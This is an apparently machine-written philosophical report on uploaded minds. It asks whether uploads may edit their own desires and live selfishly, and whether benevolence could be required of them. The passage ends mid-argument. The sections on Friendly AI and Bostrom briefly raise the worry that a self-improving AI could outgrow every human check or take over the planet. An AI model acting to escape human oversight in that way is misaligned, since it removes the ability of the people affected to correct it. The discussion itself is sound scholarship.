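# Uploaded minds: the right to self-modify and live selfishly, and the case for requiring Friendliness

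## Uploaded minds and the two questions about them

An uploaded mind, or upload, is a person whose mind runs as a software emulation of a particular human brain. Nobody has made one yet, but people have argued about uploads for more than thirty years because software allows things that a biological brain does not, and some of them bear on what persons may do and what they owe each other. For instance, an upload might rewrite its own desires. This raises two questions. May an upload modify its own mind as it likes and then live mainly for itself? And could anyone justify requiring every upload to hold altruistic values, including uploads who do not want them?

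### What an upload is

"Emulation" has a stricter meaning here than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target, while an emulation does so by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory, or report that there was none. So an upload has the person's motives as well as her manner, and if she cared about strangers before the scan, the upload cares about them too, for the same reasons.

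The most likely route to an uploaded mind, described in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025), starts with high-resolution microscopy of brain tissue. This requires slicing the brain, so the original does not survive. Software then traces the neurons and synapses to build a three-dimensional map, modellers work out how the mapped cells behave, and a computer runs the resulting model. Basic models now cover nearly all the neurons of a worm and of a fruit fly, though Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. A human emulation is probably a few decades away, according to *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (Allen Institute, May 2026).

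Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the one whose brain was scanned. Linssen and Koene assume that emulation is feasible and think an emulated individual would potentially have a claim to human rights. Both sides in the dispute over uploads' values likewise assume, for the sake of argument, that an upload is a person. Without that assumption, a rule about uploads' values could not violate anyone's liberty, and editing an upload would be no more serious than editing any other computer file.

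### Copying, speed, backups and editing

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) gave an early analysis of what it would mean for persons to be software. He supposed that engineers learn to model small pieces of a brain, such as cells or synapses, long before they understand the whole. They could then move a mind to a computer without knowing how the mind works, as a programmer can port a program to a new machine without understanding it.

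Anyone who can read out the state of an uploaded mind can copy it to a second machine while the first keeps running. The two people are identical at first and then drift apart. Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who will agree to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. Even a few such lawyers will keep making copies until the wage falls to the lowest any of them would accept. By then, a large fraction of all contract lawyers will be copies of one woman, and her values will have spread with them.

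An upload's speed depends on its hardware. Hanson estimated that a human-shaped body seven millimetres tall could hold a brain running about 260 times faster than a biological one, on roughly 16 watts. If a court took a year to hear a case against such an upload, the upload would have about 260 subjective years to prepare. Hanson expected steep hierarchies, with some uploads perhaps "gods" in comparison to others.

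Backups are the most benign of the four features. If an accident destroys an upload, its latest stored state can go into a new body, which Hanson thought would make those who could afford it nearly immortal. A backup made before an edit can also reverse the edit, if somebody is willing to run it.

Both questions depend on editing, the feature of uploads Hanson said least about. Engineers who understand only the smallest parts of a brain cannot do much delicate work on its desires. He foresaw crude methods equivalent to drugs or even torture, which he did not advocate. He noted that they might work better on uploads than on us because the experimenter can restart from an identical mind as often as he likes. He expected finer work, such as merging copies or splitting off partial minds, at the end of the upload era. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* has a later scenario in which engineers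 isolate single cognitive modules and connect them to modules from other people's uploads. Linssen and Koene raise the possibility that the scan itself edits the mind. If the reconstruction misses synapses, memories could be lost with them, and the patient would have changed before she had any say in it.

The values of an uploaded population can shift even if nobody edits any of the uploads. In Hanson's economy, only the uploads willing to work for low wages multiply, so after enough copying most uploads have the values of a few unusual volunteers.

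### How a word for AI came to be used of people

The term "Friendliness" comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) used "Friendly AI" for AI systems whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, however far the systems improve beyond the human level. One of his brief summaries of the aim included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The capital letter marks a technical term. A Friendly AI must have stable benevolence towards other minds, but it need not be chatty or have anything like the human instinct for friendship.

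The reason for requiring Friendliness in an AI was that a system able to improve itself might outgrow every human check. An upload that runs fast and edits itself could do the same, so if an AI must be benevolent to be allowed that much power, somebody will want to require benevolence of uploads too. Yudkowsky wanted an AI's Friendliness to be less likely to fail than an upload's morality, which could fail through "inherent turpitude or a messed-up self-enhancement". *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise describes an uploaded human as both very powerful and disconnected from humanity, though it also counts such a mind as an AI more or less aligned with human values.

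The case for requiring Friendliness of AIs is harder to extend to uploaded people than it looks. An AI has no motives until a designer supplies them. *What is Friendly AI?*, an explanatory article on Ray Kurzweil's website, compares forcing Friendliness on an unwilling AI to charging an open door, since a properly designed AI wants to be Friendly from the start. An upload already has desires of her own and may well resist.

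Yudkowsky's method of finding the altruistic content does not apply to uploads either. He imagined superimposing everyone's basic motives, so that the selfish ones cancel because each favors a different person, while the altruistic ones add up. This is a reasonable way to choose goals for one machine that serves everybody, but it gives no reason why any one person should give up her own selfish motives, as a rule for uploads would require.

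The word "Friendliness" never had settled content either. In April 2002 Yudkowsky wrote, in *Re: Definitions of friendliness?*, that he had never claimed a consensus on what Friendliness contains; he wanted to get the structure right and leave the content to the AI. The introduction to his *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) includes a "misleading terminology alert". In this report, a "Friendliness mandate" is any rule that all uploads must have benevolent values, whether or not they want them. The label covers a range of proposals, some much more demanding than others, rather than an established doctrine.

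The dispute developed between 1999 and 2004 on the mailing lists of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. In August 1999, a participant in *Re: IA vs. AI* called altruism "the default state of intelligence" and said that selfishness takes work. Someone replied that existence takes work too, and that this doesn't make it irrational. The next month, a member who posted as den Otter said he would rather join an uploading team than rely on controlling an AI. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Artilects & stuff*, replied that if an uploaded Otter could keep any of his motives, selfish or not, while becoming superhuman, then the same pattern would work for building a reliably benevolent superhuman mind. In March 2000, a message in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* made the selfish case for uploading on the grounds that an upload can outsmart other uploads or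 make deals with them, which a mere human cannot do with a superhuman AI. Another message in that thread warned that a person who keeps none of her thoughts, emotions and initial motivations is dead. Related material from these years includes a 1999 thread called "Posthuman mind control", Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario, in which a superintelligence blocks violations of rights, and a 2004 exchange about selfish uploads on SL4, a smaller list.

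### Selfish lives, predatory lives and kinds of rule

Much of the heated argument on those lists came from conflating different things, starting with what "selfish" means. A selfish person puts their own interests first without violating anyone's rights, while a predatory one violates them. Hanson worried about predation: pirates who steal one copy of an upload and torture millions of illicit duplicates into working as slaves. An upload who earns a wage, buys computing power with it and gives none of it away is only selfish, so an argument for stopping the pirates does not by itself apply to her.

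The proposed rules differ just as much. A conduct rule limits what an upload does but not what it wants, much as ordinary criminal law does. A minimum-values requirement applies to the upload's values, but only requires respect for the rights of others that later edits will not remove. A full-altruism requirement demands that every upload give other people's interests equal or nearly equal weight to its own. The last two are Friendliness mandates, but a conduct rule is not, because an upload can comply with it without any benevolence. An objection that defeats a full-altruism requirement may not defeat a minimum-values requirement.

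It also matters when someone imposes the values. A maker can build them into a new digital person (any software mind with the moral standing of a person, whether uploaded or made from scratch) before anyone exists who could refuse. A government or an uploading company can make them a condition of uploading, or of a later enhancement such as faster hardware, and the applicant can decline and stay as she is. An authority can also alter an existing upload who objects. This is the hardest to defend, because it overrules a person with settled wants. Conditions seem gentler, though how much gentler depends on what the applicant loses by refusing. A dying patient who refuses loses her life, and in Hanson's economy people who stay biological lose much of their earning power.

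### Autonomy, paternalism and the harm principle

Both sides use three ideas from moral and political philosophy. The first is autonomy, which means governing oneself by desires and values that one accepts on reflection. A smoker who hates his craving and gives in to it is acting on a desire of his own that he doesn't endorse, and he would be more autonomous without it. Editing his mind could remove the craving, but someone else could use the same tool to install a desire that he would have rejected.

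Paternalism is limiting a person's freedom for that person's own good, as seat belt laws do. There are stronger examples on the mailing lists. In *Definitions of friendliness?*, a message from April 2002, Lee held that everyone would be better off uploaded by a kindly AI "whether they realize it or not". A participant in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, from September 2000, would have offered people like the Amish a choice, then forcibly uploaded those who refused and erased their memory of it so that they could carry on as before. He admitted that this was ethically "iffy".

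John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. His own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason, although his friends may argue and plead with him. Mill did not extend this liberty to children. He also thought that a person can harm others by doing nothing, and that the law may compel some positive acts, such as giving evidence in court. The principle therefore rules out paternalism towards competent adults, but it does not rule out a Friendliness mandate, whose defenders say that they are protecting everybody else. It is unclear whether making harm more likely already counts as harm under the principle, although we do punish drunk drivers who get home without hitting anyone.

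### The upload who deletes her sympathy

Suppose an upload wants to delete her sympathy for strangers and use all her computing power for her own pleasure. She is of sound mind, owns the computing power outright, and doesn't intend to harm anyone.

These are separate wishes, since spending is conduct and deleting her sympathy changes what she will want afterwards. She could keep her sympathy and still spend everything on herself, feeling bad about it, as plenty of people do. She could also delete it and keep giving to famine relief on principle.

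A conduct rule lets her do both, and she breaks it only if she uses someone else's machine without permission. Although deleting is something she does, a ban on the deletion belongs with the rules about values, because it would exist to keep a particular desire in her head. A full-altruism requirement forbids both wishes, and her life before she had either would probably violate it too, as would the lives of most people now alive.

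The minimum-values requirement is harder to apply. It lets her delete her sympathy if a stable respect for other people's rights would survive, but in some people that respect may depend on sympathy. Engineers who ported her brain without understanding it could not tell by inspecting it whether hers does. They could test the edit on a copy first, but the copy would also be a person, and someone would have to decide what to do with the copy afterward.

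The timing changes who has a complaint. If a company built a new mind without sympathy, the complaint would be about the company's choice. If this upload had signed a contract that forbade deleting her sympathy, we would ask how free she was to refuse it. If she uploaded years ago with no such condition, enforcing one now means locking her out of part of her own mind or changing it.

A paternalist might stop her because she will end up lonely, but the harm principle excludes that reason. It does allow objections based on harm to strangers, but so far they have lost only help she might have given, and failing to give to charity is not usually a harm that the law may prevent. The case against her is stronger if she plans to run at 260 times human speed and make a million copies of herself, none of whom would mind if strangers suffered. By Hanson's own reasoning, though, she is unlikely to become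 a conqueror. He expected selection among uploads to favour those who spend on whatever earns a return and to weed out "frills", and she intends to spend only on frills. An upload who deleted her sympathy but kept her ambition would be more worrying.

Her wish is autonomous if she reflects on it before the edit, while she can still feel what she is about to lose, and accepts it. Her approval afterwards is weaker evidence, since the edit may have removed the part of her that would have objected.

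## The right to change one's own mind

An upload who wants to delete her sympathy would probably say that it is her mind and nobody else's business. She would be asserting two rights. One is a liberty to alter herself, which means she has no duty to stay as she is. The other is a claim against everyone else, who have a duty not to alter her without her consent.

A person can have the liberty to edit her own mind without having a claim against others editing it, or the claim without the liberty. A law that banned all edits to uploads' minds, including their own, would respect the claim but take away the liberty. A hosting company that let an upload edit anything she liked, but kept the right to revise her values under its terms of service, would respect the liberty but deny the claim. A Friendliness mandate could violate the liberty if the authority bars her from editing her own motives, or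 the claim if it rewrites them.

### From the right to life to the right to edit oneself

The best-known argument for a right to change one's own mind began as a talk at a transhumanist conference in Berlin in 2001. In *Morphological Freedom*, Sandberg (2013) defends a right to modify oneself according to one's desires, and he derives it from the rights to life and to seek happiness, which few people dispute. Both require a right to freedom, because people must be able to act in their own interest to survive, and they need room to pursue different versions of happiness since they disagree about what it is. Freedom requires a right to one's own body, because anyone who can threaten a person's body can make that person obey any demand. Sandberg infers a right to change the body, whether by dyeing one's hair or by changing sex, from the rights to freedom and to one's own body. He then argues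 that thinking is not separate from the body, so freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity, and a ban on changing brain structure would keep people from mental states they could otherwise have reached.

An upload has no body in the ordinary sense, but Sandberg's reason for a right to one's body also applies to the computer that runs her. It applies more strongly, because whoever controls the computer can pause or edit her without having to threaten her. The last step of his argument fits her case almost exactly.

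That step supports only a presumption in favour of the edit, which a good enough reason could outweigh, because any rule keeps people from some mental states. A ban on arson, for example, rules out the experience of watching a fire one has set. Sandberg originally made the stronger claim that obligations to other people can never overrule morphological freedom. Sandberg's later essay, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, says that other moral duties limit this freedom. That is more plausible, but we still have to work out what those duties are.

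Sandberg treats the right as a negative one. Other people must leave a person alone to change or to stay as he is, but they don't have to help. If someone wants green skin, that is his own problem, and it would be unreasonable to demand support from people who think the change is harmful or immoral. A negative right may not help an upload much. She needs editing software, spare computing power and probably somebody to restore her backup if the edit goes wrong, and a company that declines to provide these hasn't violated her right. Critics made a similar complaint about the right to change one's body. Carrico, for example, argued that real consent requires things like trustworthy information, a guaranteed income and universal healthcare. Sandberg regards this as mostly the usual quarrel between liberals and social democrats over resources.

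The negative form has the advantage of also protecting people who refuse to change. Sandberg imagines a health official who sees disabled citizens as an expense and makes them accept a cure. The official thinks he is doing society good, but he overrides people who see the disability as part of who they are. An official who imposed benevolence instead of a cure would be enforcing a Friendliness mandate. Sandberg adds that a central authority's mistakes affect everybody, while an individual's mistakes affect only that individual. This is a good reason to leave biological people in charge of themselves, but it is weaker for uploads, because an upload who edits herself badly could then make a million copies with the same mistake.

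### Self-ownership and individuality

A shorter argument for the liberty starts from property. John Locke wrote in the seventeenth century that every man has a property in his own person, and libertarians such as Robert Nozick later built on the idea. If a person owns herself, she may use herself, change herself, and exclude others, as an owner may with a thing. Deleting her sympathy is then like knocking down a wall in her own house. The argument yields both the right to self-modify and the right to live selfishly, whether or not the edit is wise or even good for her.

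Self-ownership is hard to apply to an upload because it is unclear exactly what she owns. She may own her mind but rent the machine it runs on, in which case her right to keep people out conflicts with the landlord's right to his hardware. She doesn't own her copies, so testing a risky edit on one without its consent would be trespass. Locke also thought self-ownership had limits. He believed that people were God's workmanship, and he denied that they had a right to destroy themselves or agree to become slaves.

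Mill argued instead from individuality, giving two reasons in the third chapter of *On Liberty* for letting people live in unusual ways. Other people learn from these "experiments in living" which ways of life are worth having. The person also benefits, because judgement and even moral preference, like muscles, develop through use, and someone who lets others choose his plan of life needs only the ability to imitate. Sandberg adopts the first reason. Nobody can know in advance what a radical modification will be like, so the people who try it first provide information for those who are more cautious. He suggests that they may owe the rest of us a record of what happened.

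Mill's second reason is the harder one to reconcile with a mandate, because an upload exercises no judgement in acquiring benevolence that somebody else installs. But it also counts against some of the edits that uploads might choose for themselves. Someone who deletes a temptation never has to resist it again, and Mill might have thought that her self-control would weaken from lack of use.

### Desires about desires

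The arguments so far protect foolish edits as much as sensible ones. A further argument is that editing one's desires can make a person more autonomous. It relies on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drug. A second-order desire is about another desire, such as wanting to want the drug or wanting not to want it. If a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, she has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. He called a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton, and thought it was not a person.

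Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but does not want to act on that desire. A biological addict can avoid his dealer or ask a doctor for help, and may well relapse anyway. An uploaded addict might be able to delete the craving itself, though nobody knows yet whether a craving can be separated enough from the rest of a mind to be removed. If she deleted it, she could still take the drug if she ever saw a reason to, but she would no longer have the desire she kept giving in to. If autonomy means governing oneself by desires one accepts on reflection, the edit would make her more autonomous, and a rule against it, even one meant to keep her mind intact, would prevent that gain.

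She could also end the conflict by keeping the craving and deleting her wish to be rid of it. Her desires would then agree, and Frankfurt would call her a willing addict. But if she did this at the height of the craving, she would have used the editing tools to serve the desire she had disowned. So agreement between the two levels of desire can't be the whole test. We also have to ask which of the desires she had before the edit led her to make it.

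We also have to ask who made the change. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a brain emulation called Emma, whose makers built her from the scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is a digital person but not an upload of anyone. Her makers want her to be safe and useful. When she starts to believe it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, they delete the belief and tune her until she deeply holds the values they approve and finds them authentic. Emma could probably pass any test based on whether her desires agree with each other.

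Bradley and Saad call this wrongful brainwashing. They also object that the company impairs her ability to modify her own values, which they call wrongful stunting. The company has therefore violated both the claim and the liberty. Bradley and Saad present these wrongs as challenges a developer would have to answer, and don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

### Deleting a conscience, or the power to choose

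Removing a craving is an easy case because almost everyone would be glad to lose it. Removing a conscience is a harder one, and Sandberg didn't try to settle it. He set aside "deliberate changes in the motivational systems of the brain", along with mental illness and beings that are not yet persons, as special cases in which volition becomes problematic. He said that any ethical system has its messy borderlands. This is fair enough for a talk about bodies, but most of the dispute about uploads concerns these borderline cases.

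In a later essay, Sandberg follows the philosopher Patrick Hopkins in considering three foundations for a right to enhancement. If the right rests on autonomy, changes that undermine autonomy contradict the right and fall outside it. If it rests on the person's interests, it does not cover changes that defeat those interests, as permanently lowering one's own intelligence nearly always would. If it rests on a human nature whose key feature is openness to self-change, that openness is the one thing a person may not remove.

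On all three foundations, an upload probably has no right to delete her capacity to choose. It is much less clear that any of them rules out a right to delete her conscience. Without one she could still make plans, approve of her own desires and revise them later, and Frankfurt said explicitly that second-order volitions need not express a moral view. The best argument against the edit probably appeals to her interests, since these are usually thought to include friendship, and people without a conscience tend to make bad friends. But that is an argument that the edit would be imprudent, rather than that she has no right to make it.

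Mill's discussion of slavery supports the same conclusion. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he considers a man who sells himself into slavery. Society normally leaves a person's voluntary choices alone out of respect for his liberty. This man is giving up his liberty permanently, so that reason no longer applies, and the principle of freedom can't require that he "should be free not to be free". An upload who deletes her capacity to choose gives up more than the slave, who can at least want to escape. An upload who deletes her conscience can still choose, even if others dislike her choices.

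Mill's remedy doesn't work well for self-modification, however. He wanted the contract to be void so that the man could walk away. An edit takes effect without anyone enforcing it, so declaring it void afterward would change nothing. Somebody who agrees with Mill must either stop the upload from making the edit or restore her from a backup without asking her. Both are far more intrusive than declining to enforce a contract.

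Some defenders of liberty reject Mill's exception. Nozick believed that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. Others could point out that we already let people give up all their future choices. A competent patient may refuse a life-saving operation, and it would be odd if an upload could have herself erased but could not have her will removed. Joel Feinberg thought that a fully voluntary choice should stand, but that the law may reasonably refuse to recognize any choice of slavery because it is so hard to verify that one is fully voluntary. His position seems the most useful for uploads because it turns a dispute about what an upload may give up into the practical problem of checking that she means it. Peter Suber had a similar worry in his essay on deep self-modification.

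Kant would object even if her choice were fully voluntary. He held that people have duties to themselves, because each of us must respect the humanity in ourselves, meaning our capacity to reason and set ends, and must not treat it as a mere means to comfort. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he used this idea to argue against suicide and drinking oneself into a stupor. The same argument would also apply to deleting the capacity to choose, which would incapacitate her permanently.

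Kant's objection, unlike Mill's, also applies to deleting one's conscience. Kant described a person with no moral feeling as morally dead, and said we should not avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons to spare ourselves the painful sympathy we would feel there. For him, autonomy meant binding oneself by the moral law, so an edit that made an upload unable to respond to that law would destroy her autonomy. On Frankfurt's account, she might keep it. Whether an autonomy-based right covers deleting a conscience therefore depends on whether Kant or Frankfurt is right about autonomy.

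Marcus Singer replied in 1959 that duties to oneself make no sense. If an upload owes a duty to herself, she also holds the matching right, so she can release herself from the duty whenever she likes, which means it doesn't bind her. Kantians can answer that she owes respect to the humanity in her and has no standing to waive it. The liberty side's better reply is that Kant classed these as duties of virtue, which he thought no outside authority could enforce. So even if Kant is right that the upload has a reason not to alter her conscience, that doesn't give anyone else permission to stop her.

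Defenders of the right to self-modify accept interference to prevent harm to others. Bostrom (2005) argues in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that some people will transform themselves into something degraded, just as some lead unworthy lives now, and that the proper responses are education and persuasion. He thinks a liberal democracy should normally restrict morphological freedom only when someone abuses it to harm another person. But he says that anyone who intends to create, or become, a being capable of taking over the planet must ensure that it has humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. Bostrom, one of the best-known defenders of morphological freedom, would therefore not extend it to every upload who wants to be both very powerful and free of a conscience.

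### The claim against being altered

Hardly anyone thinks a stranger may rewrite a person's desires, so the claim against such interference needs less defending than the liberty to change oneself. People are wary of changing their moral traits even when the choice is theirs. In a survey of students that Sandberg cites, between 35 and 54 per cent were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, rote memory or mathematical ability, but only 13 per cent would enhance their empathy and 9 per cent their kindness. They were most reluctant to change the traits they thought central to who they were. Requiring uploads to be fully altruistic would impose on them roughly the kind of change that most of those students declined.

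The law protects minds mostly by protecting bodies. If an intruder injects a sleeping person with harmless saline, he violates her right to bodily integrity even if she never notices. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg 2021) examines proposals to protect the mind in its own right. In 2014 the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed a right to mental self-determination, which would cover cases such as a restaurant spiking drinks with an appetite enhancer or somebody secretly modulating a person's brain through an implanted electrode. They imagined a government that could change beliefs and desires without causing pain or harming the body, and argued that since it obviously must not do this, people must have a right against it.

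Douglas and Forsberg think this is too quick, since governments might have to refrain simply because such meddling usually does more harm than good. They instead compare two cases. In one, a barista slips a mild antidepressant into the coffee of a customer who looks a little down. In the other, she slips an asthma drug into the coffee of a customer who looks wheezy. The physical intrusion is about the same, but drugging the sad customer seems worse, or at least wrong in an additional way, which suggests a separate duty not to interfere with other people's minds. This argument rests only on intuition, and Douglas and Forsberg are "not at all convinced" that the law should recognise the right. They also leave its boundaries open. A persuasive argument can change a mind a great deal without violating the right, so the means matter as well as the size of the change.

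An upload would depend on a right of this kind for nearly all her protection against being edited without permission. She has no body to injure, and the only other wrong may be trespass on a computer, which wrongs whoever owns the computer. At least the distinction between means is easy to apply to her, since others may try to change her mind by arguing with her but not by editing her file without permission.

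Bublitz has since defined the right more broadly. According to *Critical Reflections on the Need for a Right to Mental Self-Determination*, a reply to him, the right includes claims against altering minds and against "imposing legal duties pertaining to them". A government that ordered uploads to edit themselves to be benevolent would violate this right, even though it altered no one's mind itself.

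Existing human-rights law gives inner thought special protection. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights both protect freedom of thought, conscience and religion. They allow states to limit how people manifest their beliefs, for instance to protect public safety or other people's rights, but not the thought itself. In 1993 the UN Human Rights Committee said that states may not limit freedom of thought and conscience at all. So a state can't justify interfering with someone's thoughts by citing the benefits, as it can with most other rights. If uploads had these rights, a rule about their conduct could be permissible, but a Friendliness mandate would look like interference with thought itself.

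What counts as interference is less clear. Douglas and Forsberg report that the lawyer Susie Alegre reads Article 9 as including a right not to have one's thoughts, broadly understood, manipulated, while others read it more narrowly as a right against state indoctrination or brainwashing. Many states also permit compulsory psychiatric treatment, so the protection is less absolute in practice than on paper. In *Protecting the mental realm*, Istace advises establishing what existing law covers before adding new "neurorights".

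UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in Samarkand in November 2025. According to Smedley (2025), it entered into force on 12 November. It is not legally binding, but Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that its provisions are for states, research organisations and companies to consider. UN News (2025) lists freedom of thought among its aims, which it explains as individuals keeping control over their mind and body. In March 2026 the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) and its Canadian and German counterparts were still using a brochure to introduce the Recommendation to policymakers.

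These texts support a claim against interference with one's mind much better than a liberty to change it oneself. Bublitz and Merkel do include a freedom to determine the contents of one's own mind, but a treaty that forbids the state to manipulate thoughts doesn't entitle anyone to mind-editing software or establish whether a person may delete her own conscience.

It is also doubtful that they would cover uploads, since they were written with human beings with brains in mind. An article in Gizmodo warns that the law might treat an emulation as a non-person and leave it open to "destructive editing". According to a summary by Inserm (2026), the French medical research institute, the draft of UNESCO's Recommendation defined neurotechnology to include devices, systems and procedures that directly measure or modulate the nervous system. Scanning a brain clearly fits that definition, but editing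 the resulting software fits only if an emulated nervous system counts as a nervous system. The draft also classed data about the structure and function of a nervous system as sensitive personal data, so the law might first protect an upload's mind as confidential data about the patient whose brain was scanned.

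## The right to live selfishly

The upload who wanted to delete her sympathy also wanted to spend all her computing power on her own pleasure, and people who would leave her mind alone may still object to that. Her defenders can reply that a selfish life is morally permissible, so she does nothing wrong by putting herself first. Or they can concede that she acts wrongly but deny that anyone may stop her. If the second reply is right, it rules out a requirement that uploads be fully altruistic, even if the first is wrong.

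### A right to do wrong

Jeremy Waldron defended the second reply in a 1981 article called "A Right to Do Wrong". One of his examples is a lottery winner who gives nothing to charity. We may think that he ought to give but that we have no right to force him. Both can be true, since a claim against interference doesn't make his choice a good one. *Defending the Right to Do Wrong* describes the right to do wrong as a right against the enforcement of duty.

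So far this shows only that such rights could exist, but Waldron also argued that they must. We usually defend a right by pointing to a whole area of life, such as speech or friendship, where people's choices shape who they become. If the right covered only the morally acceptable options in that area, it would leave out many of the choices that matter most. Muñoz's *The Right to Do Wrong*, a review of Mark Osiel's book of the same name, gives choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream as an example of the harmless choices that would remain.

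*Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) replies that the permissible options need not be so dull, because some are morally better than others and people can form their characters by choosing among them. That seems right for ordinary morality, under which a person may give a little or a lot, or become a nurse or an oboist. But it helps less against a requirement of full altruism, because an upload who must give nearly everything has few permissible options left through which to form her character. The reply therefore works best when morality leaves her many options, but in that case she hardly needs a right to do wrong.

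Wright (2009), in *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses*, finds a different gap. If rights exist to serve autonomy, it is unclear why others should not interfere with particular acts that don't serve it. For example, someone who joins a racist group and stops listening to outsiders is probably not becoming more autonomous. Wright answers that the people who would interfere are fallible and biased, so general rights work better than case-by-case judgement. This answer may be weaker for uploads, because an authority willing to experiment on a copy could test an intervention on it first.

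Wright's version also protects people only when they don't know that they are acting wrongly. In one form of his argument, we must be able to justify a restriction to the person we restrict, and we can't do that if she doesn't know the act is wrong, perhaps because she doesn't care whether it is. Oddly, an upload who keeps her conscience and feels guilty about her selfishness then loses the protection, while one who deletes her conscience might gain it. Waldron's own version avoids this, since it protects the guilty lottery winner too.

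A more important limit, which Waldron's critic William Galston pointed out, is that the right can cover only wrongs that violate nobody else's rights. *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?* (2021) accepts a claim against interference for "suberogatory" acts, which are permissible but reflect badly on the person who does them, and denies that the right extends to violating other people's rights. Whether the right protects an upload who refuses to help a person in need therefore depends on whether he has a right to her help. If he does, her refusal violates it, and she isn't living a selfish life in the sense used here. Libertarians deny that strangers have such rights. Most other people accept at least some taxation for the benefit of the poor, which suggests that they think others have a claim on part of what she owns. They could tax her for that part without requiring her to welcome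 the tax.

*Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of Pomona College class notes on Waldron, includes a student objection that would narrow the right further. Perhaps a racist speaker has only a right not to be bludgeoned, and others may drown him out. Even this smaller right would matter a lot to an upload, because rewriting her motives is much closer to bludgeoning than to heckling. But she couldn't complain if people called her selfish or refused to do business with her.

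Osiel thinks societies rely on this kind of pressure more than they admit. His example is bankruptcy law, which can be generous partly because shame deters people from filing when they don't need to. Muñoz notes that this shame also falls on people who are bankrupt through no fault of their own. An upload could delete her sense of shame, but it would still affect her if nobody would rent her a processor.

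### How much morality demands

Waldron's argument leaves open whether the lottery winner acts wrongly. Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) contains the best-known argument that he does. Singer assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care are bad, and that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, anyone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in and save the child, even if it ruins his clothes. Singer denies that the child's distance matters morally, or that it matters whether a million other people could help equally well. It follows that affluent people ought to give until giving more would harm them about as much as it helped others. He also offers a weaker principle, which requires us to help only if we can do so without sacrificing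 anything morally significant, and thinks that even this would change how we live a great deal.

An upload could face a version of Singer's pond every day. Suppose a thousandth of her computing power would restart a person whose machine has failed and whose only backup is in storage. Giving it up would barely reduce her pleasure that evening and would give him his life back. Even people who dislike Singer's conclusion about famine relief may find it hard to say that she does nothing wrong by leaving him in storage.

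Bernard Williams objected to reaching such moral conclusions by adding up everyone's interests. In his "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, could get a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it, so the results seem to favour accepting. Williams thought that anyone who concludes on these grounds alone that George should take the job has misunderstood what a commitment is. George acts from his convictions, and he can't treat them as just more preferences to add to the total without losing his integrity.

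The objection protects some selfish lives better than others. An upload who has spent a century on a novel can say that it is the point of her existence. An upload who wants as much pleasure as possible can say this less clearly, and neither has much of an excuse for ignoring the man in storage when saving him would take her only an evening. Editing complicates the objection, because someone might tell the novelist to delete her attachment to the book so that she could abandon it without losing anything she cared about. Williams would presumably answer that this only moves the sacrifice earlier, since the person who has to agree to the deletion still cares about the book.

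Susan Wolf's "Moral Saints" (1982) questions whether perfect altruism is a good goal. She defines a moral saint as a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. Some saints are happy because they care about nothing as much as other people's welfare, and others suppress their own wants out of duty. Either way, a saint has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand, and Wolf thinks a life without any such interests is strangely barren. Her complaint would apply to the full-altruism requirement even if engineers could produce the happy kind of saint, as they might be able to, so that nobody felt frustrated.

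However, Wolf argued that being morally better isn't always a better way to be, not that morality asks less of us than Singer thought. Similarly, Egan and Weatherson (2004) argue in *Prankster's Ethics* that a world containing only moral saints would be improved by adding a few mostly harmless pranksters, even though the pranksters would be doing wrong. If they are right, we can regret a rule that makes every upload a saint without approving of any particular thing a selfish upload would do.

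### Scheffler's prerogative and Kagan's objection

Samuel Scheffler tried to say how much weight a person may give to her own interests. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), he proposed an "agent-centred prerogative", a permission to do less than the most good when doing the most good would cost too much. His reason was that people have concerns of their own that don't depend on how much those concerns matter from an impartial point of view. A simple version of the rule is:

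*A less good act is permissible if its shortfall in overall good ≤ M × the cost to the agent of the better act.*

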